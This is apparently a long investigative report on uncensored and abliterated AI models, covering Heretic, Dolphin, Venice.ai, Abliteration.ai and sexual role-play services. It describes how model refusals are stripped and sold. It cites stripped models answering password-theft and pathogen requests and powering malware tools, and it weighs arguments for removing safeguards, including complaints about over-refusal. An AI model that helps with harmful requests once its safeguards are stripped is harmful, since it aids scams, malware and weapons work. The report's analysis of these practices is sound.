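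The bigger difficulty is that Lin, Li and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, whatever the reason. Their most striking statistic, over 19 million downloads for one model, is for Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model. The French company Mistral released it without any moderation mechanisms, as the researchers note, so it had no safeguards to strip and the figure doesn't show the reach of a stripped model. Many of the people who downloaded it were presumably developers who wanted a starting point for their own models.

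The 8,608 models in Sokhansanj's collection had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, slightly more than the 38.4 million of one ordinary Qwen model. Download counts overstate the number of users, because a person who runs a model on a new rented machine usually downloads it again.

The figure of 3,471 comes closest to the number of times somebody has stripped a model and published the result, but it is out of date. At 338 a month, the total would pass 6,000 before the end of 2026, though that rate comes from a new tool's first months and may not last.

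### What the volunteers gain

Little of this activity is secret. As NPR pointed out, abliterated models are on Hugging Face and GitHub, which are ordinary public sites. Representative Andy Ogles had described them as available on "kind of the black market" after researchers showed some to members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. The uploaders use pseudonyms, but so do many people who share free software.

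Their earnings are hard to estimate because 10a Labs counted uploads, not income. Stripping a small model takes at most a few dollars' worth of computing, and Hugging Face stores and delivers the files, so someone who strips one model, as most of them do, hardly needs funding. Donations or borrowed computers would be more useful to a large repackager. Mradermacher's 2,905 copies averaged three to four a day for more than two years, enough to keep machines busy even when the work is automated.

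Reputation can be worth more than donations, but only to a few volunteers. Dolphin's creator won a commission from Venice.ai. Georgi Gerganov, who wrote the software that runs many compressed models, founded a company backed by two well-known Silicon Valley investors. His software works with any open model, stripped or not, which suggests that investors are more likely to fund general tools than stripped models.

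The word "uncensored" also attracts an audience. The YouTuber PewDiePie used it to describe Ajax, a model meant for home computers (Downing, 2026, *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*). The label alone doesn't show whether Ajax had its refusals removed or was never trained to refuse.

Many of these people may have no particular views about safety. The student behind RichardErkhov converts almost anything, and some repackagers make what users request. Others probably enjoy the technical problem, or want a model that will write the fiction they like. Weidmann was unusual in explaining his reasons publicly.

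### Weidmann's argument and the replies

Weidmann, who died in November 2026, was a German software developer who lived in India and worked remotely. He gave NPR three arguments for removing refusals.

He argued that an AI model is a tool for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that like any tool, it will have some criminal users. He also objected that a "very small set of entities", meaning the big AI companies, decides what is acceptable, which he said creates "a stifling intellectual climate that I do not want to work in". His third argument was that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that "will lock in power structures forever".

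In his last post on GitHub, he returned to the second argument. According to the Free Press Journal's *German AI Researcher Found Dead In Locked Room At Bhopal Home* (2026), he described AI as a lens that might slowly come between people and the world. He wrote that shaping that lens independently was "nothing less than the fight for humanity in you".

Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, worries most that a stripped model can encourage its user. He describes abliterated models with a "bubbly persona" that praise the idea of building a bomb, and he fears the effect on somebody with no other social contact. This is a reason to doubt the comparison with a search engine, which may return the same facts but doesn't encourage the user. The cheerfulness probably comes from the original developer,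 who trained the model to be friendly and relied on refusals to keep it from responding that way to questions about bombs.

Independent evidence supports Weidmann's complaint about who sets the rules. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested how models respond to requests for political criticism. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech rules and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones. However, the board used commercial services, so some refusals may have come from the services' filters, which stripping a model would not remove.

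Ball and Hackemann, two researchers at LMU Munich, make a related argument in the university's *The other side of AI safety*. They say the methods that reliably stop a model from giving dangerous answers can equally stop it from giving legitimate information. Whoever controls the training can use them for either purpose.

This is a good reason to remove some refusals, but a weaker reason to remove them all. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to discuss subjects that Beijing censors, and the retrained model still refused to help with explosives or human trafficking. Someone who objects mainly to political censorship could do the same. Weidmann's objection went further and would still apply, because a company would be choosing which refusals to keep.

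The argument about power is harder to answer. A government or a large company can strip an open model for a few dollars or train one that never refuses, so refusals mostly restrict people without such resources. Vetted access would lift that restriction for some of them, but the developer would decide who qualified, which is the arrangement Weidmann opposed.

Large companies still have more power than ordinary people using free stripped models, because they have better models and far more computers. Security researchers told NPR that companies using the best closed models to find and fix flaws may keep an advantage over attackers using open ones. If so, stripped models do less harm than critics fear and less to spread power than Weidmann hoped.

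He also treats "anyone else" as one group, when the main worry about stripped models is what a few members of that group might do. According to the security company Alice, one user on a cybercrime forum wanted to get past a model's refusals to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic. Weidmann accepted that such people would use his tool. How much that matters depends on how much harm one person can do with a model's help, which will grow as open models improve. Many people who value open access would tolerate some scam calls, but far fewer would tolerate a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

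Weidmann was working to keep Heretic available in case Hugging Face and similar sites took abliterated models down. The program is open-source, so others can maintain it without him.

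## Dolphin and Venice.ai: a hobby model commissioned by a company

Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, began giving away uncensored models in 2023, and sponsors soon paid for his computing. By 2025 Venice.ai, a chatbot company with its own cryptocurrency, had made a version of his Dolphin model the default for its users. Venice reportedly takes in more than $70 million a year, but its prices suggest that little of this comes from per-token charges for Dolphin.

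### Hartford's case for models without refusals

Many open assistants of early 2023 learned to chat from ChatGPT's answers and picked up its refusals. In the May 2023 blog post *Uncensored Models*, Hartford gave four reasons for wanting models without those refusals.

He wrote that ChatGPT follows American culture and law with a liberal slant, and that people with other backgrounds or politics should have models that suit them. He also objected that refusals get in the way of lawful uses, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it, erotic role-play or asking about bombs out of curiosity. He argued that a model on his own computer should do what he wants, as his toaster and car do. His technical argument was that anyone who wants to give a model their own limits needs to start from one that doesn't already have somebody else's.

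Hartford told 404 Media, in *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, that safeguards belong "in the hands of the service providers", so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could each set their own. His blog post also called it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions. His position is more moderate than that of Weidmann, who objected to companies deciding what a model may say.

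Hartford's plan is weak because nobody has to add the limits back, and a person running the model at home has no service provider to do it. 404 Media ran an early Dolphin model this way and asked it about suicide. The model first gave a warning and a hotline number but described methods when the reporter insisted.

A commenter on Hartford's post asked whether removing answers Hartford considered biased, as well as refusals, would just give the model his own bias instead. 404 Media's test suggests that removing refusals does not make a model neutral. Dolphin answered that science does not support claims linking race and intelligence, while another of Hartford's uncensored models answered that there was "some evidence" for them.

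### Who paid for Dolphin

Hartford announced the project in *Dolphin* in July 2023. Microsoft researchers had described Orca, a model that learned from detailed explanations by GPT-4, but Hartford doubted that Microsoft would release the training examples. He and other developers made their own set, with about 1 million answers from GPT-4 and 3.5 million from GPT-3.5, and left out the refusals. They planned to train several companies' base models on it. The early Dolphins were therefore mostly models that had never learned to refuse, rather than finished assistants whose safety training had been removed.

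A company called Chirper.ai contributed money and advice. TheBloke, whose account was then a leading source of compressed models, compressed and publicized Hartford's.

In August, Andreessen Horowitz, a better-known sponsor and one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms, announced grants to developers of open-source AI. *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023) listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among the kinds of work that advance the field, along with adapting models to less powerful computers. The firm received no shares in return for the grants.

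Hartford told 404 Media that the firm paid for the computing Dolphin needed and had no control over the project beyond deciding whether he should thank it publicly. The firm also planned a dinner for the recipients, hoping it would lead to some startup ideas. It did not say how much money it was giving.

That November, Hartford wrote in *My Own AI Server Cluster* that the first Dolphin, with 13 billion parameters, was "a flop". He still had a computing budget and decided to buy machines instead of renting them so that he could continue with other projects afterwards. He planned to put eight servers with 64 GPUs in his garage.

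By May 2026 Hartford was designing a programming language, which he described in *The With Programming Language* (2026). Companies that rent out AI chips had supported him in the meantime. On his blog, Hartford thanks TensorWave for access to its servers. In a guide to AMD chips posted there in January 2026, he thanks another sponsor, Hot Aisle, gives its price of $1.99 per GPU-hour, and asks readers to mention his name when they sign up.

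In the same guide, Hartford presents himself as an independent researcher "without VC funding or corporate backing". But by then the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had given him a grant, though not an investment, and at least three companies had helped him with money or machines.

### Why so many applications use Dolphin

Dolphin models power 499, or about 30%, of the applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, mainly because they are in Ollama's library. Ollama also promoted uncensored models. According to a summary by Plushcap, an Ollama blog post cited Hartford's argument and showed such models directly answering harmless questions, such as how to make spicy mayonnaise.

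10a Labs gives a second reason, Hartford's large output of 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face. Dolphin also had a head start because it appeared more than two years before Heretic made stripping easy.

Many programmers probably use Dolphin because it is convenient, not because they compared it with the alternatives. Far fewer applications are built on huihui-ai's models, but they have more GitHub stars in total than the Dolphin ones. Some Dolphin projects are plainly meant for attacks. One user built a hacking assistant with 201 stars and a malware generator with 25, both on the same older version of Dolphin.

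### The model Venice commissioned

10a Labs reports that Venice commissioned Dolphin's creator to make the model Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition. Its developers call it a "collaborative project" in FriendliAI's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?*, and neither source gives a fee. It is also unclear how much of any payment went to Hartford. Quixi AI, the current name of the group he founded, directs visitors to a separate account for Dolphin, and OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025) lists dphn.ai as the developer.

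The developers started from Mistral Small, a finished assistant with 24 billion parameters, then fine-tuned it and edited its weights directly. This Dolphin is therefore a stripped model in the strict sense, unlike the early Dolphin models. The developers say they wanted the "most uncensored version" of the Mistral model for Venice, and Venice made it the default for all its users.

They also argue to businesses that a downloaded model stays the same. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude can change or withdraw their models, sometimes without notice, which can break software that companies have built on them.

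Venice reports that the model refuses 2.2% of requests. OpenRouter's *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop*, an announcement of the model, compares this with 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini. These promotional figures depend heavily on the choice of requests. Claude answers most everyday questions, so a test on which it refused 71% must have consisted largely of prompts likely to provoke refusals. The 2.2% can't be compared with Sokhansanj's results for other stripped models, because he used different prompts.

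Volunteers posted 73 copies of the Venice Edition on Hugging Face, about 30 times the average for a stripped original. The volunteers included Mradermacher and Triangle104, two of the largest repackagers. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 12 gigabytes, so people can run it on a good gaming computer without paying Venice. Venice may still benefit, because copies that keep the model's name advertise the company.

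Venice also offers models it did not commission. One is a safety-stripped version of the Chinese model GLM 4.7 Flash that someone made with Heretic, and others generate sexual images.

### What customers pay for

Erik Voorhees, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange ShapeShift, and Jesse Proudman, who had sold a cloud company to IBM, started Venice in 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026) reports that Venice's app gives access to more than 200 models. They include ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so customers may well come to Venice without wanting a stripped one.

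Consumers can subscribe to Venice. Its *Pricing* page lists a free plan with ten text prompts a day, a Pro plan at $18 a month with unlimited text prompts, and a Pro Plus plan at $68. Videos and the most expensive models require extra credits, which cost a dollar per 100 according to Datawallet's *Venice AI Explained*.

Programmers who connect their own software to Venice usually pay by the token. In the table, prices for unrestricted models come from 10a Labs, and prices for mainstream models come from modelcompare.dev (2026), as listed on 28 September.

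| Model on Venice | Type | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury 2.5 | Mainstream | $0.05 |
| Venice Uncensored 1.1 | Unrestricted | $0.20 |
| Venice Role Play Uncensored | Unrestricted | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mainstream | $6.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Fast | Mainstream | $12.00 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Mainstream | $37.50 |

Venice does not seem to charge extra for the lack of refusals. GPT-5.5 costs about 31 times as much as Venice Uncensored, probably because it is far more capable and its weights are not public.

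The third way to pay is with Venice's cryptocurrency, VVV. Venice created 100 million VVV tokens and gave half away, according to Bankless. Owners can lock up (stake) their VVV to receive a share of Venice's computing capacity instead of paying for each request. They can also use staked VVV to create a second token, DIEM. Each DIEM provides $1 of credit a day indefinitely, according to Beluga.

Venice uses part of its revenue to buy and destroy VVV, which reduces the supply and tends to support the price. Most customers have little to do with the token; only 8% of users pay in cryptocurrency, according to a brief by the Chinese financial news site 中财网, *隐私AI平台Venice融资6500万 估值10亿成独角兽* (2026).

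### How big Venice is

Venice raised its first outside money in July 2026, when a group led by the cryptocurrency investment firm Dragonfly invested $65 million. The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026) reports that the investors received 8.98% of the shares and 1.5 million VVV. They also received the right to buy another 5 million VVV over eight years for about $66.5 million.

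The $1 billion valuation comes from the company and does not quite fit these terms. At that valuation, $65 million should buy at most 6.5% of the shares. Paying $65 million for 8.98% implies a value of about $724 million, or less if some of the money was for the tokens. The Block does not explain the difference.

Cryptocurrency may also make up a good part of the company's value. Venice owns more than 30 million VVV tokens, which would be worth roughly $400 million at about $13.30 each, the price at which the investors can buy more.

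The figures for users and profit are company claims too. Venice reported 400,000 registered users in January 2025 and more than 3.5 million in July 2026, and it says it became profitable in the first quarter of 2026. 中财网 reports 3 million "active" users but only about 850,000 unique visitors. These numbers are hard to reconcile unless "active" means registered, and many people who register probably never come back.

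The Block reports that Venice's annualized revenue is over $70 million, without giving a breakdown. Venice says it processes 1.3 trillion tokens a month. If it charged for all of them at the price of Venice Uncensored, which is $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.90 per million output tokens, it would earn roughly $3 million to $14 million a year. Most of the revenue therefore probably comes from subscriptions, images and video, or more expensive models.

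If all the revenue came from full-price Pro subscriptions, about 324,000 people would be paying, fewer than one in ten registered users. Some may subscribe mainly for the unrestricted models, but the available figures don't show how many would leave if Venice dropped those models and kept only its promise of privacy.

### What Venice promises about privacy

Venice says it stores conversations on users' own devices and does not keep their prompts. Proudman points out that people now ask chatbots about illnesses, legal trouble and their relationships. If the company kept records, a breach, a disgruntled employee or a government subpoena could expose all of this information.

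According to The Block, Venice encrypts requests and routes them through an outside intermediary, and it offers paying subscribers end-to-end encryption for certain models. Without end-to-end encryption, the machine running the model has to decrypt a prompt to answer it, so customers must trust that nobody keeps a copy. Venice sends prompts for GPT or Claude to OpenAI or Anthropic anonymously, but they still contain any personal details the user typed.

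The same promise makes misuse harder to police, because a company that keeps no conversations can't search them for someone planning a crime. It could still block some requests as they arrive. SiliconANGLE reports that Venice admits its lighter limits raise questions about misuse but says it has some safeguards against illegal activity. However, OpenRouter advertised the commissioned model as having no server-side filtering. The safeguards may apply only to Venice's own app, not to the access it sells to programmers.

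### Adults choosing their own limits

Venice says it treats its users as adults and gives them more choice. This argument is strong when the user bears most of the consequences, as with erotic fiction or a frank question about drugs. It is weaker when the user's choice could hurt people who had no say in it, such as the victims of a scam email. 10a Labs found 77 projects on GitHub that use either Venice's paid access or the commissioned model. Most of the types it names are unremarkable, such as chatbots and coding assistants, but at least one project is a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to cybercriminals.

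In these projects, the programmer chooses the limits, not the person using the finished application. Venice has advertised that its own service requires no account, which leaves it few ways to check that a user is an adult.

One clone among 77 projects is weak evidence of harm, and 10a Labs does not report how many people used the clone. Its maker could easily have chosen another stripped model, since thousands were available for free. Venice probably made the work more convenient, because programmers who use its paid service don't have to pay for suitable hardware.

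Hartford's argument gives a better reason to criticize Venice. He wanted the company running a service to set its limits, and he accepted that popular public chatbots should resist dangerous questions. Voorhees told The Block that he wants Venice to be "a mass market consumer app" for at least a few hundred million people. That is the kind of service Hartford had in mind, yet Venice gave every user, by default, a model designed to refuse as little as possible.

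Venice could tighten its rules and cut off projects that break them, but it doesn't keep prompts, so it would need another way to detect abuse. These measures also wouldn't affect anyone who has already downloaded the commissioned model or one of its 73 copies.

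## Abliteration.ai: unrestricted models sold to security teams

Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, California, removes refusals from large open-weight models and sells access to the modified versions. It targets professionals, especially security testers, and sells them software for setting their own limits. Its prices fell during 2026 while other hosts began to offer the same models. There is little public evidence about who pays for the service, and the easiest buyers to identify are resellers.

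### The company and its models

The company probably dates from 2025. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* gives that year, and the company's website has a copyright notice that reads "© 2025 Social Keyboard, Inc." Sales seem to have begun in January 2026. The *Abliterated Model* page on modelcompare.dev lists 6 January as the first model's release date, and the company launched that month on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products. Product Hunt's *abliteration.ai* page shows that it had one follower there on launch day.

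Abliteration.ai's *abliterated-model* lists test scores for this first model, including 82.1 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. It also reports that the model refused three of 100 requests in a public collection of harmful prompts. The company did not name the original model beside these scores, so a buyer could not tell whether the alteration had lowered them.

A larger model followed in July. On 31 August the company launched a version of GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. GLM-5.3's license permits commercial reuse. The company advertised its version for offensive hacking, testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) and red teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses).

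The company claims that it removed only the model's refusals and left its reasoning and coding unchanged. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. It tested models on 21,600 up-or-down decisions under uncertainty and found that abliteration changed how they decided, even though the decisions had nothing to do with refusals. Security teams rely on models for similar judgments, such as which of 50 possible flaws to investigate first. A separate test would be needed to show how much the company's own model changed.

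Buyers also have to trust Abliteration.ai's claim that it made its own stripped version of GLM-5.3. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company can verify this. Other people have published stripped versions of the model for free, and a host could download one and sell access to it, probably without customers ever knowing.

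The cheaper model released on 23 October is based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another Chinese model, and can read images as well as text. The original's full name ends in "1017", which probably stands for 17 October. If so, the company altered it and put it on sale within six days.

### Falling prices

In January, Abliteration.ai charged about $5 per million tokens for both input and output. By May, its price list offered 6.67 million tokens for $20, or $3 per million. modelcompare.dev's *Abliterated Model Large* lists the July model at $5. The October prices below come from LiteLLM's *Abliteration*, a guide for programmers who use LiteLLM's software to access many AI services.

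| Month in 2026 | Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | First model | $5 | $5 |
| May | First model | $3 | $3 |
| July | First large model | $5 | $5 |
| October | First model | $1 | $3 |
| October | GLM-5.3 version | $3 | $5 |
| October | DeepSeek version | $1 | $2 |

The first model's input price fell by 80% in nine months. That helps customers who run agents, because an agent usually sends its whole working history back to the model at every step. Repeated input costs a tenth of the normal input rate if the company still has it in temporary storage.

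Competition probably explains much of the fall in price, though computing may also have become cheaper. The first model's input price is still five times what Venice.ai charges for its own uncensored model.

### Rules the customer writes

Businesses can also buy the Policy Gateway, a program that checks every request and answer against rules the customer has written. According to Abliteration.ai's *Platform overview*, the program can allow a request, refuse it, rewrite it, redact part of it or escalate it to a person. It attaches a reason to each decision and sends the record to the customer's security-monitoring software. Customers can test a new rule without enforcing it, or enforce it on a small share of requests first.

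Abliteration.ai's *LLMs for Security Teams* includes a sample policy for a firm that tests other companies' defenses. The policy lets the model write code that exploits a flaw, but removes passwords and personal data from the text. It escalates requests for deceptive messages and anything outside the agreed scope of the test. It also limits each employee to 2 million tokens a day.

Eric Hartford, Dolphin's creator, wanted whoever provides a service to control its safeguards, and Abliteration.ai sells roughly that arrangement as its Policy Gateway. The company's *Policy Gateway* describes it as a paid add-on, and a customer who buys only access to the model gets none of the gateway's rules. The gateway protects the customer from its own employees and users, but because the customer writes the rules, it does little for outsiders whom the customer might want to harm.

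In May the Policy Gateway came in three monthly plans: $600 for 200 million tokens, $2,000 for 667 million and $6,000 for 2 billion. Each plan works out to $3 per million tokens, the same rate as the cheapest ordinary plan. If those tokens also cover use of the model, the company was charging nothing extra for the rules and was using them to win large, regular orders.

### What the company keeps and what it blocks

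Abliteration.ai promises not to store prompts or answers. According to its *Zero Retention* (2026), the company processes them in memory and keeps only token counts, request times, error codes and billing details. The Policy Gateway also stores its decisions, but not the text that led to them.

Security testers have a good reason to want this, because their prompts may describe a client's network and its vulnerabilities. A stolen archive of such prompts would show attackers how to break into many companies.

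The company also tells customers that it investigates abuse and can suspend accounts. As at Venice, the lack of stored text makes this harder, and the company would have to rely on outside complaints, payment details or unusual usage.

A company spokesperson told Gizmodo that the models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and they cannot make images or video. To block those two subjects, the company must check requests or answers in some way. It could block others the same way without keeping any records, but it has chosen to let customers decide on nearly everything else.

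### Intended customers and known customers

The company markets itself to security teams, people who test AI systems for weaknesses, content-moderation companies and developers who need training data. Moderators may want a model to produce examples of abuse to test their filters. The company sells developers custom datasets that include the model's reasoning, which it says the leading commercial services leave out. Its website has also advertised creative writing, and its menu once included a page on role-play.

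Far less is known about the company's customers. Berean Labs, a free tool that looks for security flaws in websites, has "Powered by Abliteration.ai" in its description. But it appears under Abliteration.ai's own account in Product Hunt's *help Abliteration*, so it may be an in-house project rather than an independent customer.

Resellers are easier to find. modelcompare.dev lists NanoGPT as a seller of the first large model, at the same $3 and $5 that the company charges. Routeway sells the GLM-5.3 version as *Abliterated Model Large V2* for $5.25 per million tokens, for both input and output. That is exactly 5% more than $5, so Routeway may be adding a margin to an older flat price of $5. Neither listing shows who the final users are or how many there are.

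The software directory Moge estimates on its page *abliteration.ai* that the company's website had about 32,000 visits a month between March and May. Outside estimates of web traffic are rough, and programmers who use the service through their own software have little reason to visit the site. The figure also predates the GLM-5.3 version, which brought the company most of its publicity.

The company says testing AI agents was one of the first uses to attract strong demand. Banks and other large firms want to know whether somebody could trick their agents into unauthorized actions, and a model that will write such tricks helps them find out. This is plausible, but it is the company's own account of its sales.

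### Why legitimate work runs into refusals

Security work is especially likely to trigger refusals because an attacker and a tester often type the same request. Code that shows whether a flaw is still open can also exploit it. The difference is whether the system's owner has agreed to the test, which the model can't verify.

After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology, according to Gizmodo. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (Wright, 2026) describes similar complaints about other leading models. These complaints show that mistaken refusals happen, but not how often, because people who get a useful answer rarely post about it.

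The company's own figure of three refusals in 100 comes from a set of harmful requests. It shows how readily the model helps with things that other developers meant to block, so it does not measure the problem either. A buyer with lawful work would learn more from a test of the stripped model, the original GLM-5.3 and the main closed models on legitimate security tasks.

The company's strongest selling point is that even rare refusals can be a serious nuisance in automated work. If an agent needs 200 steps to test a website and the model wrongly refuses 1% of steps at random, the chance of finishing without a refusal is about 13% (0.99^200). At a refusal rate of 0.1%, it is about 82%. Real refusals tend to cluster around certain subjects, and a well-designed agent can rephrase a request and try again, so refusals may disrupt fewer runs than these figures suggest. But someone has to build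 and maintain those workarounds, and a change to the provider's rules can break them.

### Vetted access as the alternative

OpenAI and Anthropic offer vetted access to less restricted models for cybersecurity work. The developer checks the customer because the model can't distinguish a security tester from a criminal. In Sokhansanj's experiment, claiming to be a researcher made models more likely to provide technical content. Anyone can type such a claim, but proving it to a company is harder.

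A customer of Abliteration.ai avoids nearly all of this. In January, the company asked new users for only an email address and a password, and advertised that it required no phone verification. Its terms for security work require written permission from the owner of any system being tested, but users did not have to show that permission to sign up. Card payments leave a record of the customer, but a stolen card would identify the wrong person.

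Fame Systems says identity checks are poorly suited to separating legitimate use from abuse, and warns that barriers to access could exclude smaller providers. Both points have some merit. A criminal can have valid identification, and a freelance tester may find it harder than a bank does to satisfy a large developer. But identity checks are useful even if they miss some bad customers, because they discourage people who fear being traced and give investigators a starting point.

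Vetted access also lets the developer watch for suspicious use, change the limits or withdraw the model, and some firms will dislike all three for legitimate reasons. A tester whose contract forbids sharing a client's data, for example, might prefer a host that stores nothing. For many other professionals, a vetted closed model is probably the better product if they can get it, because the best closed models are still ahead of the best open ones.

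### Why customers rent a free model

Customers can download a stripped GLM-5.3 for free, but they need machines to run it. A rough calculation shows how much they would have to use the model before running it themselves saved money.

Assume that the model needs one machine with eight data-center GPUs, and that each GPU rents for $2 an hour, close to the $1.99 that Hot Aisle was charging in January. Both figures are assumptions, and the real requirement could be higher or lower. The rent for a 30-day month would be:

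8 GPUs × $2 × 720 hours = $11,520

At $3 per million tokens of input and $5 of output, modelcompare.dev puts the cost of a typical agent step at 3.9 cents. Such a step sends 12,000 tokens to the model and gets 600 back, so the average price is about $3.10 per million tokens. The break-even point is therefore:

$11,520 ÷ $3.10 ≈ 3,700 million tokens a month

That is about 295,000 agent steps a month, or one every nine seconds, day and night. If temporary storage let 10,000 of the 12,000 input tokens be billed as repeats at the reduced rate, a step would cost 1.2 cents and the customer would need 960,000 steps a month.

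Few small security firms work on that scale. In May, the $20 plan covered 6.67 million tokens, less than 0.2% of the break-even amount. Revenue from 576 customers on that plan would cover the host's rent for one machine, if the machine could serve them all. The company can charge for a model whose stripped weights are free elsewhere because it is selling a share of an expensive machine. It does not offer its own altered weights for download.

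Self-hosting can cost less than the monthly figure, because customers can also rent machines by the hour. A ten-hour test on the same machine would cost $160, which would buy about 4,100 steps from Abliteration.ai. A firm running many agents at once could easily use more steps than that in ten hours. It would need an engineer to set up the system, but it would then control its own data instead of relying on Abliteration.ai's promise. The hosted service makes most sense for customers with light or irregular use, and for those without such an engineer.

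### Rival hosts

Little stops others from copying Abliteration.ai. Hosted uncensored models were still rare in October 2025, but a year later AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offered stripped versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each from several providers. Abliteration.ai was selling stripped versions of the same two models.

AllModels can send a request to the cheapest provider, and it automatically tries another if that one is overloaded or offline. This is convenient for customers but bad for any host hoping to charge more. It also means shutting down one host might barely interrupt service for its customers.

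Another rival, Shannon AI, offers "uncensored" models for red-team research, according to Product Hunt's *Felix Devon*. With so many sellers of similar models, the Policy Gateway may matter more to Abliteration.ai than its current prices suggest, because a business that has written its rules in one company's software will find it harder to switch sellers.

### The dispute over misuse

Wright reports that TechCrunch got the company's AI to write code for stealing passwords saved in the Chrome browser and to comply with a request about cultivating a dangerous pathogen. A security tester might use the password code, but it is much harder to see why a service for security teams needs to answer the pathogen request. The company could block that subject, as it blocks self-harm. The test showed that the AI would answer, but it did not establish that the instructions would have worked.

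The timing of the October launch also drew criticism. Earlier that week, researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly seven in ten websites. The company described its cheaper model as a tool for "product owners and defenders", and Wright replied that attackers could use it just as well. The model can help both groups. Defenders urgently needed help that week, but they had to fix every vulnerable site, while an attacker needed to find only one unpatched site.

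Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy institute, calls it "alarming" that American companies can sell dangerous capabilities without regulation. Gizmodo notes that no federal policy requires developers to include specific safeguards, and that the government's voluntary pre-release checks exempt open-source models. The Combating Terrorism Center has published a proposal for obligations that would also cover inference providers.

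Some of the loudest warnings about stripped models come from companies with competing products. In *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* (2026), Wright argues that fears about open-weight models have at least as much to do with winning the AI race at home as with safety. Anthropic, for example, would gain if customers moved from stripped models to its vetted service. This commercial interest is a reason to check Anthropic's evidence carefully, but the TechCrunch test came from a news organization that sells no competing product.

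Hosting lets someone who could never set up an eight-GPU machine open an account in minutes and use a stripped model for a few cents per step. The company can fairly answer that its service adds little, since stripped copies of the same models are free and rival hosts sell them too. That is nearly true of cost, because most criminals can afford to rent a machine for a few hours, but hosting also removes the technical work.

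Evidence that this has led to harm is thin. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. The report cites the Counter Extremism Project, which monitors extremist groups, and does not connect the person to Abliteration.ai. Developers can't see what people ask a model running on a home computer, so anecdotes like this may be the only evidence available to outsiders.

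## Muah.AI and sexual role-play: paying consumers

Muah.AI sells sexual chat with invented partners for $19.99 a month or more. Part of the service has run on Dolphin models that anyone can download for free. Sexual role-play is the most common service among the web applications that researchers have traced to uncensored models. It is less clear how much of the demand depends on stripped models, because people also use ordinary models for a lot of role-play.

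### How much of the demand is role-play

In role-play, the model plays a character and the user talks to it. The scene can be a fantasy adventure, a romance or explicit sex. About one in five American adults has used AI to simulate a romantic partner, according to Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, cited in Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). That figure includes people who tried it only once or never paid.

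The best usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed there, while programming made up 15% to 20%. Open-weight models handled roughly a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025, so their role-play came to about 17% of the total.

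Most role-play did not carry a sexual label. Across open and closed models, 15.4% of role-play tokens were tagged "Adult", while nearly 60% were tagged as role-playing games. The true sexual share may be higher, because the tagging software read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. The opening of a prompt often describes the persona, and the explicit part can come much later.

The sample has other weaknesses. OpenRouter tagged only about 0.25% of prompts, all from users who had agreed to share data for a discount. People who want to keep a sexual conversation private are probably less likely to accept that offer. The tags go back only to May 2025, and OpenRouter can't see what people do with models on their own computers.

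The 52% also doesn't measure demand for stripped models. OpenRouter had hardly any uncensored models at the time, so most of this role-play probably ran on ordinary open ones. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that users like open models partly because content filters often restrict them less. For many stories, those lighter restrictions may be enough. The most-used role-play models in late 2026 were still ordinary releases, led by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Hy4 flash, according to OpenRouter's *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage*.

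The 52% figure may be out of date. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) reports that Chinese open models alone accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's usage by June 2026, as developers moved their easier tasks to cheaper models. That shift probably reduced role-play's share of open-model traffic, even if the amount of role-play kept rising.

Uploaders' descriptions give more direct evidence about uncensored models. Of the uncensored models that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified, about 30% (3,446) advertised sexual role-play, and only 413 advertised offensive hacking. The descriptions reflect what uploaders expected people to want, which may differ from what people did with the models.

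### Tracing the models behind web applications

For the same study, the researchers searched seven directories of AI tools and collected 853 applications advertised as uncensored. GPT-4o and human reviewers narrowed these to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. The researchers checked each application's settings pages, user discussions and network traffic to find out which models it used.

The models are known for only 65 of the 188 applications, and 52 of those 65 applications used at least one uncensored open model. That is 80% of the 65, but 28% of the 188. The models used by the other 123 are unknown.

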